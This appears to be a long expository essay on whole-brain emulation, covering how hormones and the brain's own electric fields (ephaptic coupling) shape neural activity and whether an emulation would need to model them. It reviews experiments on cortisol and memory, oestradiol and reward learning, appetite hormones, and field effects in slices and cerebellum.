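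An emulation may not need global parameters. It already simulates the neurons that release the modulators, and the wiring map shows where their axons go, so it could calculate local release from their spikes. Dividing a human brain into cubes a tenth of a millimetre across gives about a billion cubes, so tracking four modulators in each would add about 4 billion variables, compared with something like 100 trillion synapses. The receptor matrix would be much harder to obtain, but a model with four global levels would need it too.

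## Hormones and the chemistry of the body

Most hormones, unlike the brain's own dopamine, come from tissues outside the skull that a brain scan doesn't cover, such as the adrenal glands, the ovaries, fat and the stomach lining. The brain influences many of these tissues, but food, infection and other hormones do too, so spikes alone don't determine what reaches the brain in the blood.

### From the blood to the neuron

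The walls of most blood vessels in the brain form a tight seal, the blood–brain barrier. Steroid hormones such as cortisol and oestradiol cross the barrier easily because they dissolve in fat. Protein hormones need a transporter or a gap in the barrier. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) describes several small brain regions that lack the barrier. One, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, senses salt.

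A steroid can act on a neuron slowly or quickly. It acts slowly through receptors inside the cell, which attach to DNA and change how often the cell reads particular genes. The cell then has to make the proteins, so the effects usually take tens of minutes to hours, and they can last for days. It acts quickly through receptors at the membrane, which can change the neuron's activity within seconds or minutes. Oestradiol acts in both ways, according to *Estradiol and social withdrawal in addiction*.

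The route determines which changes in the blood a neuron can follow. Let *c* be the hormone's level and *e* its effect on the neuron, with

$$\tau\,\frac{de}{dt} = c - e$$

If τ is 6 hours, a smooth daily rise and fall in *c* produces a swing in *e* about 54% as large. A wave that repeats every three hours produces a swing only 8% as large, so a modeller could replace that wave with its average. If τ is 5 minutes, *e* follows both waves almost perfectly. Real cells are more complicated than this model. *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency* notes that gene activity can pulse with cortisol, although the resulting proteins build up more slowly.

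### Fixed, replayed and closed-loop supply

The simplest way to give an emulation a hormone is to hold the hormone at its normal average level, as in the clamping test. A replayed supply instead follows the changing levels recorded from the original person. In a closed loop, the emulated brain controls simulated glands, and their hormones in turn affect the brain.

Suppose bad news triples a person's cortisol within half an hour, and half the excess then disappears every 70 minutes. Suppose also that the person recalls things poorly while the level is more than twice normal. If the news comes at 3 pm, poor recall lasts until about 4.40. An emulation with fixed cortisol would recall things normally all afternoon. One that replayed cortisol levels recorded on a day when the bad news came at 10 am would recall things poorly in the morning and normally after 3 pm. An emulation with closed-loop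 supply would have the lapse at the same time as the person.

### Cortisol and the recall of memories

The example exaggerates a real effect. In *Stress and glucocorticoids impair retrieval of long-term spatial memory* (1998), de Quervain, Roozendaal and McGaugh tested rats that had learned to swim to a platform in a tank. Glucocorticoids are steroids that include cortisol and its counterpart in rats, corticosterone. According to UC Irvine's *Hormone Released During Acute Stress Appears to Impair Memory Retrieval*, the rats received mild foot shocks a day after training. Those tested 30 minutes later swam at random, but those tested after two minutes or four hours headed for the right area.

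The shock alone therefore didn't disrupt the search, and the memory was not lost. Corticosterone peaks about 30 minutes after stress. Injecting unstressed rats with it half an hour before the test made them forgetful too, and stressed rats performed well if they had received a drug that blocks its release.

De Quervain and colleagues found a similar effect in people in 2000. Volunteers who took 25 milligrams of cortisone, which the body converts to cortisol, an hour before a test recalled fewer of the words they had learned the day before. Cortisone taken around the time of learning did not have this effect. In *Impaired memory retrieval after psychosocial stress in healthy young men* (2005), a stressful social task raised cortisol in 19 men and impaired their recall of words learned 24 hours earlier.

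Too little cortisol can also impair recall. Antypa, Vuilleumier and Rimmele (2026), in *Cortisol suppression impairs retrieval of emotional memory and changes its neural correlates*, woke 23 volunteers at 4 am and gave them either a placebo or 3 grams of metyrapone, which blocks cortisol production. Later that morning, volunteers on metyrapone reported remembering 73% of the emotional photos they had studied three days before, compared with 78% on placebo. Four days after the drug, their recall of those photos was still worse on a written test. The effect was small, and metyrapone also raises other hormones that might affect memory. In another experiment, with 18 men, a smaller dose impaired recall of emotional texts even though it lowered morning cortisol only to its usual night-time level.

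An emulation with a fixed level would therefore probably have slightly worse recall than the original person on an ordinary morning and better recall in a stressful exam.

### The same dose in different patterns

The best evidence on whether timing matters comes from *Ultradian rhythmicity of plasma cortisol is necessary for normal emotional and cognitive* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2018). Cortisol normally peaks around waking and falls to its lowest level at night, and this daily rhythm is made up of shorter pulses. The researchers blocked cortisol production in 15 healthy men and replaced it with about 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone (cortisol as a medicine) a day. Each man went through three five-day periods with different schedules, which *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2021)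 describes in full.

On the last day, the men watched a sequence of items and judged whether each matched the one two steps back or, in a harder version, three steps back. The accuracy figures cover 13 men.

| Supply | Schedule | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth infusion | 2 mg an hour from 2 am to 8 am, then 1, 0.4 and finally 0.1 mg an hour | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| Pulses every three hours | 4 mg at 3, 6 and 9 am; 2.3 mg at noon, 3 and 6 pm; 0.5 mg at 9 pm and midnight | 84.6% | 86.0% |
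| Pills | 10 mg on waking, 5 mg at lunch and 5 mg at dinner | 85.8% | 80.5% |

Only the pulses prevented a drop in performance on the harder task, but the direct comparison with the smooth infusion was not quite significant (*P* = 0.063). The men also recognised negative facial expressions 4.9 percentage points less accurately with pulses than with the smooth infusion (*P* = 0.039), so the delivery pattern seems to affect how people respond to emotion as well as how well they perform. *Transcriptional and cell type profiles of cortical brain regions* links the altered brain responses to genes involved in fast cortisol signalling. This fits the filter calculation, but the link is a correlation.

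Even the smooth infusion rose and fell over the day, so this tested whether a model could leave out the pulses and was not a full clamping test. A model probably could leave them out for many purposes, since the men managed the easier task about equally well on all three schedules. *The Functional and Clinical Significance of the 24-Hour Rhythm of Circulating Glucocorticoids* also describes seven patients with failed adrenal glands who received a continuous infusion that followed the daily rhythm. They needed less hydrocortisone than before and felt no worse.

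*Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* (Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing a replayed hormone supply. Twenty patients whose adrenal glands had failed completed both six weeks on a pump that delivered hydrocortisone in pre-set pulses and six weeks on pills. The pump made no difference to working memory or to the main outcome, the recognition of facial expressions, but patients reported less fatigue and better mood while using it. The pulses may not be the reason, because in the three patients who gave blood samples around the clock, the pump produced 17% to 54% more total exposure to cortisol than pills did at the same dose.

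The trial also shows the weakness of replay. Seven illnesses during the study required extra steroid, three of them while patients were on the pump. Healthy adrenal glands would have raised their output on their own. An emulation could replay a calm day's cortisol through a week of calm days, but it would need a closed loop to respond to an illness or a fright. The loop would have to include simulated pituitary and adrenal glands, because cortisol pulses arise from delays in the feedback between them.

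### Oestradiol, synapses and reward

Oestradiol, the main oestrogen, rises and falls over days. In 1990, Woolley and colleagues counted dendritic spines on neurons in the rat hippocampus at different points in the four- or five-day reproductive cycle. In one part of the hippocampus, spine density fell by about 30% within a day, soon after oestradiol peaked.

A loss that size could silence a neuron. In the fly model's equations, a neuron needs simultaneous spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. If it received them at 200, losing 30% of those synapses would leave 140, too few to make it fire. A real neuron might compensate by strengthening the remaining synapses, and a spine count doesn't measure memory. Still, a scan would record the synapses of only one phase of the cycle, and an emulation that never changed them would stay in that phase.

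The effect on learning is better established, at least in rats. The Transmitter's *Sex hormone boosts female rats’ sensitivity to unexpected rewards* reports a 2025 study from Christine Constantinople's laboratory at New York University. Thirsty rats started each trial by poking their noses into a port, and a tone signalled how much water to expect. Rats generally start the next trial sooner when rewards are large. Females in the high-oestradiol phases adjusted to the size of the rewards faster than males or other females. Their oestradiol level didn't affect a closely related behaviour, how long they would wait for water once a trial had begun.

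Dopamine is a likely explanation. High oestradiol enlarged both the rise in dopamine after better-than-expected offers and the fall after worse ones. In Doya's equations, a larger prediction error has the same effect as a higher learning rate. If the effective rate rose from 0.1 to 0.15, five rewards of 10 drops would raise a rat's estimate of the reward from zero to about 5.6 drops instead of 4.1.

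*Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* adds that reducing oestrogen receptors in the midbrain abolished the sensitivity to reward, which is strong evidence that oestradiol causes it. The mechanism is less certain. The rats had fewer dopamine transporters when oestradiol was high, which should leave dopamine outside the cells for longer. Yet *Sex and ovarian hormone cycles alter effects of stimulant drugs* found that mice in the same phases of the cycle released more dopamine and cleared it faster.

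The evidence in people is unclear. *Avoidance Learning Across the Menstrual Cycle* describes inconsistent results from studies that averaged only 17 women. *Sex Differences and Exogenous Estrogen Influence Learning and Brain Responses* reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 67 men and 64 women to take oestradiol or a placebo and found that the hormone influenced learning and the brain's response to prediction errors.

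An emulated rat with fixed oestradiol would still learn, but always at the speed of one phase of the cycle. Replaying a recorded cycle looks much more promising here than it does for cortisol, because nothing in the water task requires oestradiol to react to the rat's choices. The recording could therefore supply the right learning rate on each day. Over longer periods it would become inaccurate if pregnancy, illness or ageing would have changed the cycle, so an emulation meant to last for years would need simulated ovaries under the brain's control.

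### Leptin, ghrelin and the motivation to eat

Fat cells release leptin roughly in proportion to the body's fat stores, and the empty stomach releases ghrelin. Both hormones act on the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, and on the dopamine system. Skibicka and colleagues (2011) injected ghrelin into rats' brains, in a midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons, and the rats then worked harder at pressing a lever for sugar. Wren and colleagues (2001) infused ghrelin into nine volunteers, who ate about 28% more at a buffet than after an infusion of salt solution.

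Some people are born unable to make working leptin and are intensely hungry from infancy. In 1999, Farooqi and colleagues gave a nine-year-old with this condition daily leptin injections. The child's appetite fell, and the child lost about 16 kilograms in a year. Farooqi's group later studied two teenagers with the same condition. Before treatment, the teenagers wanted their favourite foods even just after a meal, but after a week of leptin they wanted those foods only when they had not eaten.

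The injections did not rise and fall with the patients' fat stores, so a fairly steady supply of leptin seems to be enough for ordinary appetite over days or weeks. The injections also let the patients respond to meals again, so something other than leptin, possibly ghrelin, was signalling the meals. Holding ghrelin constant in an emulation would remove one of the signals that make hunger depend on the last meal. Replaying the original person's recorded ghrelin levels could make the emulated person hungry at the original's lunchtime, even straight after a large simulated breakfast. The harm might be modest, since mice without ghrelin eat fairly normally and other signals evidently compensate. For appetite to match what the emulation has eaten, the meal signals have to come from a simulated gut.

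An emulation doesn't need food, and its owner might prefer it never to be hungry. But removing hunger would change how the emulated person chose to spend their time, because hunger competes with other motives.

### A simulated body

Sandberg and Bostrom propose connecting the brain model to a body simulator, which interacts with a simulated environment. The body simulator turns motor signals into movement, returns sensory signals, and can supply chemical information such as the blood glucose level. They estimate that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 metabolites, the small molecules involved in its chemistry, and that most of their levels take seconds or longer to change. They conclude that this chemistry would be simple to model compared with the brain, and suggest that basic nutrient and hormone models would be enough for the emulation to respond realistically to eating.

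They are clearly right that modeling the body's chemistry would take little computation. Updating 2,500 metabolite levels ten times a second, with a generous 1,000 operations per update, takes 25 million operations a second. They estimate that a spiking network the size of a human brain needs a billion billion. Their count of metabolites is out of date, since the Human Metabolome Database now lists more than 200,000 compounds, many of them predicted or from food. Even so, modeling all of them would take very little computation compared with the neurons.

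The list of metabolites has a more serious gap. Leptin and insulin are proteins, so a model restricted to small molecules would omit them. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for modeling proteins if necessary, and cite an estimate of 650,000 interactions between human proteins. An emulation would need only the few proteins that act as signals to the brain, but researchers still have to identify them.

An emulation that gave each hormone a single blood level would also leave out where the hormone enters the brain and what the brain makes itself. Neurons near the gaps in the blood–brain barrier receive substances that other neurons don't. Both sexes make oestrogen in the brain, according to *Dynamic dopamine signaling*, so an emulation whose simulated ovaries released the right amount into the blood could still leave parts of the brain with too little.

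Some information about the body's chemistry reaches the brain as nerve signals. The vagus nerve connects the brainstem to the heart, lungs, stomach and intestines, and Singer and Damasio note that about 80% of its fibres carry information towards the brain. A model that simulated ghrelin levels perfectly but left out the nerve signals from a stretched stomach would still get fullness wrong. The body simulator can accommodate such signals, but the chemical model won't generate them.

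The starting values for hormones may matter less than those for astrocytes or myelin. With the 6-hour time constant used earlier, an error in a hormone's effect shrinks to about 2% of its initial size within a day, if the hormone supply is right from then on. Changes the hormone has already made to synapses could last longer, but the scan can record many of them. A blood sample taken near death would be a poor guide to normal levels, because dying is likely to raise stress hormones.

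Matching the hormone supply to a particular person is harder. Two people can release very different amounts of cortisol in response to the same news, partly because their glands differ. A brain scan doesn't include the adrenal glands, so the modeller would need hormone measurements from the living person, taken on ordinary days and during stress. With a generic body, the emulation could react to stress differently from the original person even if its neurons were the same.

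## How electric fields change the firing of neurons

Hormones usually take minutes or hours to change how a neuron behaves, but electric fields act almost instantly. When ions flow through a neuron's membrane, current also flows through the salty fluid outside, so the voltage in that fluid differs slightly from place to place. Because a membrane responds to the difference between the voltages on its two sides, these variations can affect neighbouring neurons, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Electrodes placed between cells record the slow part of this outside voltage, summed over many neurons, as the local field potential. Fröhlich and Schmidt (2013) point out in *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* that neuroscientists long dismissed such fields as a by-product of the brain's rhythms.

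### The voltage around a current source

Suppose a current *I* flows out of a single point into tissue that conducts equally well in every direction, with conductivity σ. At a distance *r*, the current has spread over a sphere of area 4π*r*². Dividing the current by that area and by σ gives the electric field *E*. Adding up the field from *r* outwards gives the voltage *V*:

$$E = \frac{I}{4\pi\sigma r^2}, \qquad V = \frac{I}{4\pi\sigma r}$$

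For a current of 100 nanoamps, a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre and a distance of 100 micrometres, the voltage is about 0.27 millivolts and the field about 2.7 millivolts per millimetre.

A neuron is not a single source, because current that enters its membrane in one place has to leave in another. If the two places are a distance *d* apart, their effects nearly cancel far away, leaving

$$V \approx \frac{I\,d\cos\theta}{4\pi\sigma r^2}$$

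where θ is the angle between the neuron's long axis and the direction of the electrode. Such a pair of sources is a dipole, and its voltage falls with the square of distance. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have a long dendrite that points towards the brain's surface. Neighbouring pyramidal cells lie roughly parallel, so their dipoles add up when they are active together.

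Shape also determines how a field affects the receiving cell. The inside of a neuron is one connected conductor, so its voltage settles near the average of the voltages outside it. The membrane voltage falls where the outside voltage is above that average and rises where it is below. It therefore changes more at the ends of a long pyramidal cell lined up with the field than anywhere on a compact inhibitory neuron.

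### Why a field adds no memory

With many current sources *I*ₖ at positions *x*ₖ, the voltages simply add:

$$V(x,t) = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_k \frac{I_k(t)}{|x - x_k|}$$

The same time *t* appears on both sides, so the currents flowing at an instant fix the voltage everywhere at that instant. This quasi-static approximation ignores the time that the effect of a change in current takes to spread. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* notes that electromagnetic waves travel more slowly in tissue than in a vacuum. But at roughly 180 kilometres a second for signals as fast as a spike, the effect would still cross 10 centimetres of brain in about half a microsecond, while a spike lasts nearly 2,000 times longer.

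If all the membrane currents stopped, the field would vanish with them. It therefore can't store anything, unlike astrocyte receptors or myelin, and a scan doesn't need to measure it. By the independence test, it is a term in the equations and not a state variable. A crude version for the fly model would be

$$T\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j \kappa_{ij} I_j(t)$$

where *I*ⱼ is the current passing through neuron *j*, and κᵢⱼ depends on the distance between the two neurons, their orientations and the conductivity of the tissue. The new term acts like an extra set of connections with no delay, which link cells because they are close together and not because a synapse joins them.

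To include electric fields, the modeller has to give each neuron a shape. In the fly model, each neuron is a single point where the currents entering and leaving cancel exactly, so it would produce no field, and it has no ends for a field to act on. Adding a second compartment, or at least a length and a direction, would fix this.

### Shifted spikes and an unchanged count

Costas Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) measured how fields of natural strength affect single neurons. They cut slices of cortex from young rats and blocked the synapses with drugs. One electrode, usually 50 to 150 micrometres from a pyramidal neuron, passed an oscillating current into the slice. Another recorded the voltage inside the neuron, and several more recorded the voltage just outside it. The currents were at least 25 times weaker than those known to make a resting neuron fire.

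The table gives the results for a field that oscillated once a second. The last column shows how strongly spikes clustered at one point in the field's cycle, from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (perfect clustering).

| Current | Voltage predicted at 100 µm | Average voltage measured | Average field | Clustering of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nA | 0.07 mV | 0.07 mV | 0.74 mV/mm | 0.046 |
| 50 nA | 0.13 mV | 0.14 mV | 1.49 mV/mm | 0.060 |
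| 100 nA | 0.27 mV | 0.28 mV | 2.96 mV/mm | 0.098 |
| 200 nA | 0.53 mV | 0.55 mV | 5.86 mV/mm | 0.145 |

The point-source formula matches the averages very closely. Some of that agreement is luck, because the electrode's distance varied and individual measurements were widely scattered. The brain's own fields are typically below 5 millivolts per millimetre, so every current except the strongest produced an average field in that range.

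In 23 neurons that were not firing, the fields changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. With the 100-nanoamp current, the change was about 0.16 millivolts at 1 hertz (one cycle a second) and 0.14 at 100 hertz. Anastassiou and colleagues then injected a steady current into 25 neurons to make them fire two to four times a second, with and without the outside field. The field did not significantly change the number of spikes, but it did change their timing. At 1 hertz, even the weakest field, 0.74 millivolts per millimetre, significantly affected timing. At 30 hertz, this took a field of about 5.6 millivolts per millimetre.

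These effects are modest. If a neuron's chance of firing rises and falls smoothly over the cycle, a clustering of 0.145 means that this chance ranges from about 29% below its average to about 29% above it. For the weakest field, the figure is about 9%.

A tiny voltage can change when a neuron fires because neurons often approach their threshold slowly. If a neuron's voltage climbs 10 millivolts in 100 milliseconds, an extra 0.5 millivolts makes it fire 5 milliseconds early. If the same climb takes 10 milliseconds, it fires only 0.5 milliseconds early. This doesn't explain why the effect weakened at 30 hertz, since the membrane voltage still followed the field. Anastassiou and colleagues suggest that the currents involved in spiking, and differences between parts of the cell, may be responsible.

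Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise, and a pyramidal neuron's internal noise is 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts. A field effect of 0.16 millivolts is smaller than that, but it can still matter because a field pushes many neurons the same way at once, while noise differs from neuron to neuron. Averaging over 1,000 neurons reduces independent noise of 0.3 millivolts to about 0.01 millivolts but leaves the field's effect at 0.16 millivolts. Anastassiou and colleagues recorded from four neighbouring neurons simultaneously and found that a slow field made them tend to fire at the same part of its cycle, even though no synapses were working.

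Lee and colleagues (2024) continued this line of work by comparing classes of neuron in mouse and human cortex. The firing of pyramidal neurons followed both slow and fast fields, while that of two classes of inhibitory neuron followed mainly fast ones. The fields changed the membrane voltage in every class, so much of the difference came from how readily each class fires. An emulation would therefore need to get the excitability of its cell types right as well as their shapes. The result also suggests that the weak response to fast fields found in 2011 was not a general rule.

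In these experiments, an electrode produced the field. The results show that fields as strong as the brain's own can influence neurons, but not that neurons in a working network influence one another through the fields they produce.

### Feedback in an active slice

During deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate together between firing (Up states) and silence (Down states), up to about once a second. Slices of ferret visual cortex do this spontaneously in a dish. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, applied weak fields to such slices, including fields with waveforms recorded in living animals. The fields strengthened the rhythm and synchronized it with their own waveforms. The weakest effective field was about 0.5 millivolts per millimetre.

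They then had a computer measure the firing of neurons in the slice and immediately generate a field from it. The Up states became more regular when this field pushed active neurons towards firing more, as the brain's own field presumably does, and less regular when it pushed the other way. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, the neuroscientist Ole Paulsen calls the second result the important one, because it suggests that weakening the natural feedback loop weakens the rhythm.

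The result is persuasive but indirect. The electrodes on either side of a slice produce a much more uniform field than neurons do, so the reversed field could not have cancelled the natural one at every point. It may have disturbed the rhythm just by opposing the neurons' activity.

### Waves that cross a cut

*Neural WiFi*, by Dominique Durand, describes how his laboratory discovered by accident that waves of activity kept travelling through slices of hippocampus after the researchers had blocked synaptic transmission. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that slow waves resembling those of sleep travelled at about 0.1 metres a second with or without working synapses and gap junctions. The waves even crossed a complete cut through the slice if the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres.

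To test whether the field was responsible, the researchers measured it at one place and generated an opposing field that held it at zero, and the wave stopped there. This is a good clamping test because the natural field swings either side of zero, so zero is within its healthy range. Applied fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre could also change the wave's speed.

A field spreads almost instantly, so a wave that travels only 0.1 millimetres per millisecond can't be the field alone. Each patch of neurons must take time to respond before its own field can recruit the next patch. *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports similar speeds for oscillations too weak to cause spikes. In six slices, oscillations of 5 to 50 hertz crossed a cut at 0.10 to 0.13 millimetres per millisecond.

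Durand says that other scientists and reviewers met the idea with disbelief. Durand's findings also disagree with Anastassiou's experiments, in which fields shifted spikes but never caused them. Both findings could be right if Durand's neurons were already very close to threshold. A neuron 0.3 millivolts short of firing needs only a small push, but a resting neuron may be 25 millivolts short. Waves in a slice full of excitable neurons therefore don't show that fields trigger spikes in ordinary tissue.

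### Two halves of a ferret slice

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tested whether one piece of cortex could influence another through its natural electric field alone. They cut slices of ferret visual cortex in two, at right angles to the layers, and left the halves touching. They then triggered Up states on one side with tiny drops of glutamate. These measured about 530 microvolts where they began, 7 microvolts across the cut 1.5 millimetres away, and 3.5 microvolts at 3 millimetres. A fit to ten recording positions showed that the voltage was inversely proportional to distance to the power of 2.1, close to the power of 2 in the dipole formula.

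The researchers then changed how often they triggered Up states and watched the untreated half. In one slice, triggering at 0.66 hertz raised the untreated half's rhythm from 0.43 to 0.77 hertz, and slowing the trigger to 0.33 hertz lowered it to 0.23 hertz. The untreated half took about 17 seconds to adjust and never matched the trigger exactly. The researchers detected this influence in 10 of the 16 slices they tested. Changes in the two halves were correlated (*R*² = 0.42, *P* = 0.01), but this calculation included only those 10 slices, so it overstates the effect's reliability.

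When they turned one half upside down, so that its deep layers lay beside the other half's upper layers, the influence disappeared. The dipole explanation predicts this, because the field then pushes the receiving neurons the wrong way. But they tested only three inverted slices, and 6 of 16 normal slices also showed no influence. At that rate, all three inverted slices would fail about 5% of the time even if inversion made no difference.

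The main rival explanation is that potassium or glutamate leaked across the cut. Rebollo and colleagues put a sheet of Teflon between the halves of five slices, and the voltage still crossed. They measured the voltage but not the change in rhythm, so a leak could still have caused that change. The inverted slices are better evidence against a leak, because its effect would not depend on which way up the tissue was.

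### Purkinje cells and the pinceau

In some places the anatomy makes ephaptic coupling much stronger. Purkinje cells are the only output of the cerebellar cortex, which helps coordinate movement. Inhibitory neurons called basket cells wrap their axons around the start of the Purkinje cell's axon, where its spikes begin, forming a dense tangle called the pinceau (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex*). The pinceau contains very few chemical synapses, which led anatomists to suspect that it inhibits the Purkinje cell with an electric field.

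Korn and Axelrad reported in 1980 that they had confirmed this. Blot and Barbour (2013) repeated the experiments in *Analysis of the study of the cerebellar pinceau by Korn and Axelrad* and concluded that most of the results were probably an artefact of stimulating very many fibres at once. They then tested single pairs of cells in mice, in *Ultra-rapid axon-axon ephaptic inhibition of cerebellar Purkinje cells by the pinceau*, and found that the pinceau does inhibit Purkinje cells electrically. A basket cell's spike makes the fluid inside the pinceau briefly more positive, which lowers the membrane voltage of the enclosed axon. The Purkinje cell's firing rate drops at the same moment as the basket cell's spike, without a synaptic delay.

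The missing delay is useful because signals that excite a Purkinje cell also excite basket cells, whose inhibition would otherwise arrive late. The pinceau lets incoming signals inhibit a Purkinje cell without exciting it first. *Basket to Purkinje Cell Inhibitory Ephaptic Coupling Is Abolished* reports that mice with a mutation in a potassium-channel gene lack this coupling. Mutations in the same gene cause episodic ataxia type 1, a disease with attacks of poor coordination, but a faulty potassium channel also disturbs neurons in other ways, so the lost coupling may not cause the attacks.

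Purkinje cells also affect one another through electric fields. Han, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Ephaptic Coupling Promotes Synchronous Firing of Cerebellar Purkinje Cells*, found that many neighbouring Purkinje cells in awake mice fire within a millisecond of each other. This synchrony did not depend on chemical synapses or gap junctions. A single cell's spike changed the voltage outside the cell enough to open sodium channels in nearby axons, which can start a spike there.

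Through the electric field, a synapse that excites one cell can also inhibit its neighbours. Climbing fibres strongly excite Purkinje cells, and the current they drive into a cell's dendrites makes the surrounding fluid more negative. By the averaging rule, this lowers the inside voltage of neighbouring cells and makes their axons harder to excite. *Climbing fiber synapses rapidly inhibit neighboring Purkinje cells via ephaptic coupling* found that, in awake mice, the neighbours of an excited cell stopped their ordinary firing for several milliseconds. One neuron's climbing fibres could briefly inhibit more than a hundred Purkinje cells, but a wiring diagram would show its connections to only the seven or so on which they form synapses.

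All this evidence has the same weakness. The Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Spooky Action Potentials at a Distance* explains that researchers have few ways to change one neuron's electric field without changing anything else, so they often identify ephaptic effects by ruling out the alternatives.

### Paired neurons in a fly's antenna

A fruit fly smells with neurons housed in tiny hairs, often two to a hair. Su and colleagues (2012) found that when one neuron in a hair responds strongly, it can silence its partner without a synapse, which helps the fly process smells (Yong, *Neurons Talk Without Synapses*). Both neurons draw current from the same small pool of fluid, so a strong response in one leaves less voltage to drive current into the other. Su's group later showed that this electrical interaction, called ephaptic coupling, is enough on its own to cause the inhibition, and that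 the neuron with the larger spikes usually has the stronger effect.

Pinceaux and shared hairs are convenient to model. They are visible under a microscope, and a modeller could represent each as an inhibitory connection with no delay, without calculating the field throughout the tissue.

### Human neurons in printed channels

In *Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision*, Striebel, Habibey and colleagues (2025) built circuits of up to four human neurons grown from stem cells. They placed each cell in its own well and guided the axons through separate channels into a shared one, where they formed a bundle. Theory predicts that spikes travelling side by side will slow each other down. Each spike drives current out of the membrane just ahead of it, which raises the voltage outside the axon and makes the neighbouring axon harder to excite.

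Spikes traveled more slowly in bundled axons than in separate ones, and more slowly in circuits with several neurons than in circuits with one. Drugs that block excitatory synapses or gap junctions made no significant difference. When neurons in a circuit died, spikes in the remaining axons sped up again. Because this compares each circuit with itself, it largely rules out pre-existing differences between circuits as the reason spikes were slower in those with more surviving neurons.

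Synchrony also increased with the number of neurons, but this is weaker evidence because a circuit with more cells has more chances to produce a burst. A build-up of potassium in the channel could slow spikes too, but Striebel and colleagues think this is unlikely because the axons filled only about 2% of the channel and fired rarely. The narrow channels keep current from spreading in all directions, so the coupling is probably stronger than it would be in an open dish. The researchers say the coupling's role in living brains remains to be proven.

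### From slices to a waking brain

Much of the evidence from cortex comes from slow rhythms in which thousands of neurons fall silent and fire together. Neurons in a waking brain are much less synchronised, and the dipole formula shows how much that matters. Suppose each neuron passes 1 nanoamp between two points 0.2 millimetres apart. From 1 millimetre away, directly in line with the cell, one neuron produces about 0.05 microvolts. The total for 10,000 parallel neurons depends on how similar their timing is:

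| Timing of the 10,000 neurons | Typical voltage at 1 mm |
|---|---|
| All in step | 530 µV |
| Correlation of 0.01 between pairs | 53 µV |
| Independent | 5 µV |

If neurons were active completely independently, their combined electric field would be a hundredth of its size when they are synchronised. But a correlation far too weak to notice between any two neurons would raise the field to a tenth of its synchronised size, so fields could still matter during waking rhythms that many cells share.

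Rebollo and colleagues estimated from their model that ephaptic coupling would change a neuron's firing rate by only about 1% when neurons fire asynchronously, as they do in an awake animal. In sleep, they expect stronger effects in an intact cortex than in a slice, because each patch of cortex has neighbours on every side. In their simulation, the synchrony between a central patch and its surroundings was 0.38 with six neighbours and 0.24 with two. But human cortex is folded, and patches on opposite walls of a fold point in different directions. The results from the inverted slices suggest such patches may not help each other synchronise.

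Blocking or cutting synapses in a slice shows what a field can do alone, but a neuron in an intact brain constantly receives synaptic input that could swamp a voltage change of a few tenths of a millivolt. Experimenters can't easily repeat the test in a whole brain, because blocking the synapses would also stop most of the activity that produces the field. *Theta waves, neural spikes and seizures can propagate by ephaptic coupling* tested whether waves could cross a cut in living hippocampus, but only in four anaesthetised rats with drug-induced seizures, which are among the most synchronised forms of brain activity.

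The Purkinje cell recordings avoid this problem because the mice were awake. For the cortex, an emulation without fields seems more likely to go wrong during deep sleep than during conversation. Its slow waves might be less regular than the original brain's, and if those waves help to stabilise memories, the error could go unnoticed until the next day.

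## Whether the brain's own fields affect thought and behaviour

Fields as strong as the brain's own can shift the timing of spikes in a slice of cortex, but experiments on slices can't test whether this affects perception or memory. The classic experiments on behaving animals, done in the 1950s, tested a theory of perception. Wolfgang Köhler and other Gestalt psychologists had proposed that when an animal sees a shape, steady electric currents spread through its visual cortex in a corresponding pattern. *Horizontal Intracortical Organization in the Cerebral Control of Limb Movement*, a 1945 paper by the neurobiologist Roger Sperry, described a common presumption that "field forces" spreading across the cortex were vital for integrating its activity.

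### Metal and mica in the visual cortex

Lashley, Chow and Semmes (1951) tried to short-circuit electric currents in the visual cortex of monkeys by putting gold pins and strips of gold foil in it. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) reports that the metal did not disrupt the monkeys' vision. Lashley's team concluded that such currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

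Sperry and colleagues ran similar tests on cats. They filled the visual cortex with pieces of tantalum wire, which stayed there for months without measurably affecting the cats' vision. The cats could still make difficult pattern distinctions they had learned before the operation. In other cats, the researchers inserted upright plates of mica, an insulator, to block the currents instead. These cats did somewhat worse, but control experiments linked the impairment to tissue damage rather than the insulation.

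MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, argues that scientists misread these results. In MacIver's view, metal on the brain's surface disturbs only the part of the field that spreads outwards, while a stronger part spreads inwards, overlaps near the centre of the brain and survives. But the pins and wires were inside the cortex, not just on its surface. The claim about the centre is also doubtful, because the field of a patch of cortex weakens steeply with distance. Hunt and MacIver now say that these fields are not directed inwards or outwards. They still blame the negative result on "surface-level disruption", although their own account puts the metal in the visual cortex.

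MacIver is right that metal in one area leaves the fields in other areas intact. That matters for a theory about the whole brain, but in the theory being tested, the pattern was in the visual cortex.

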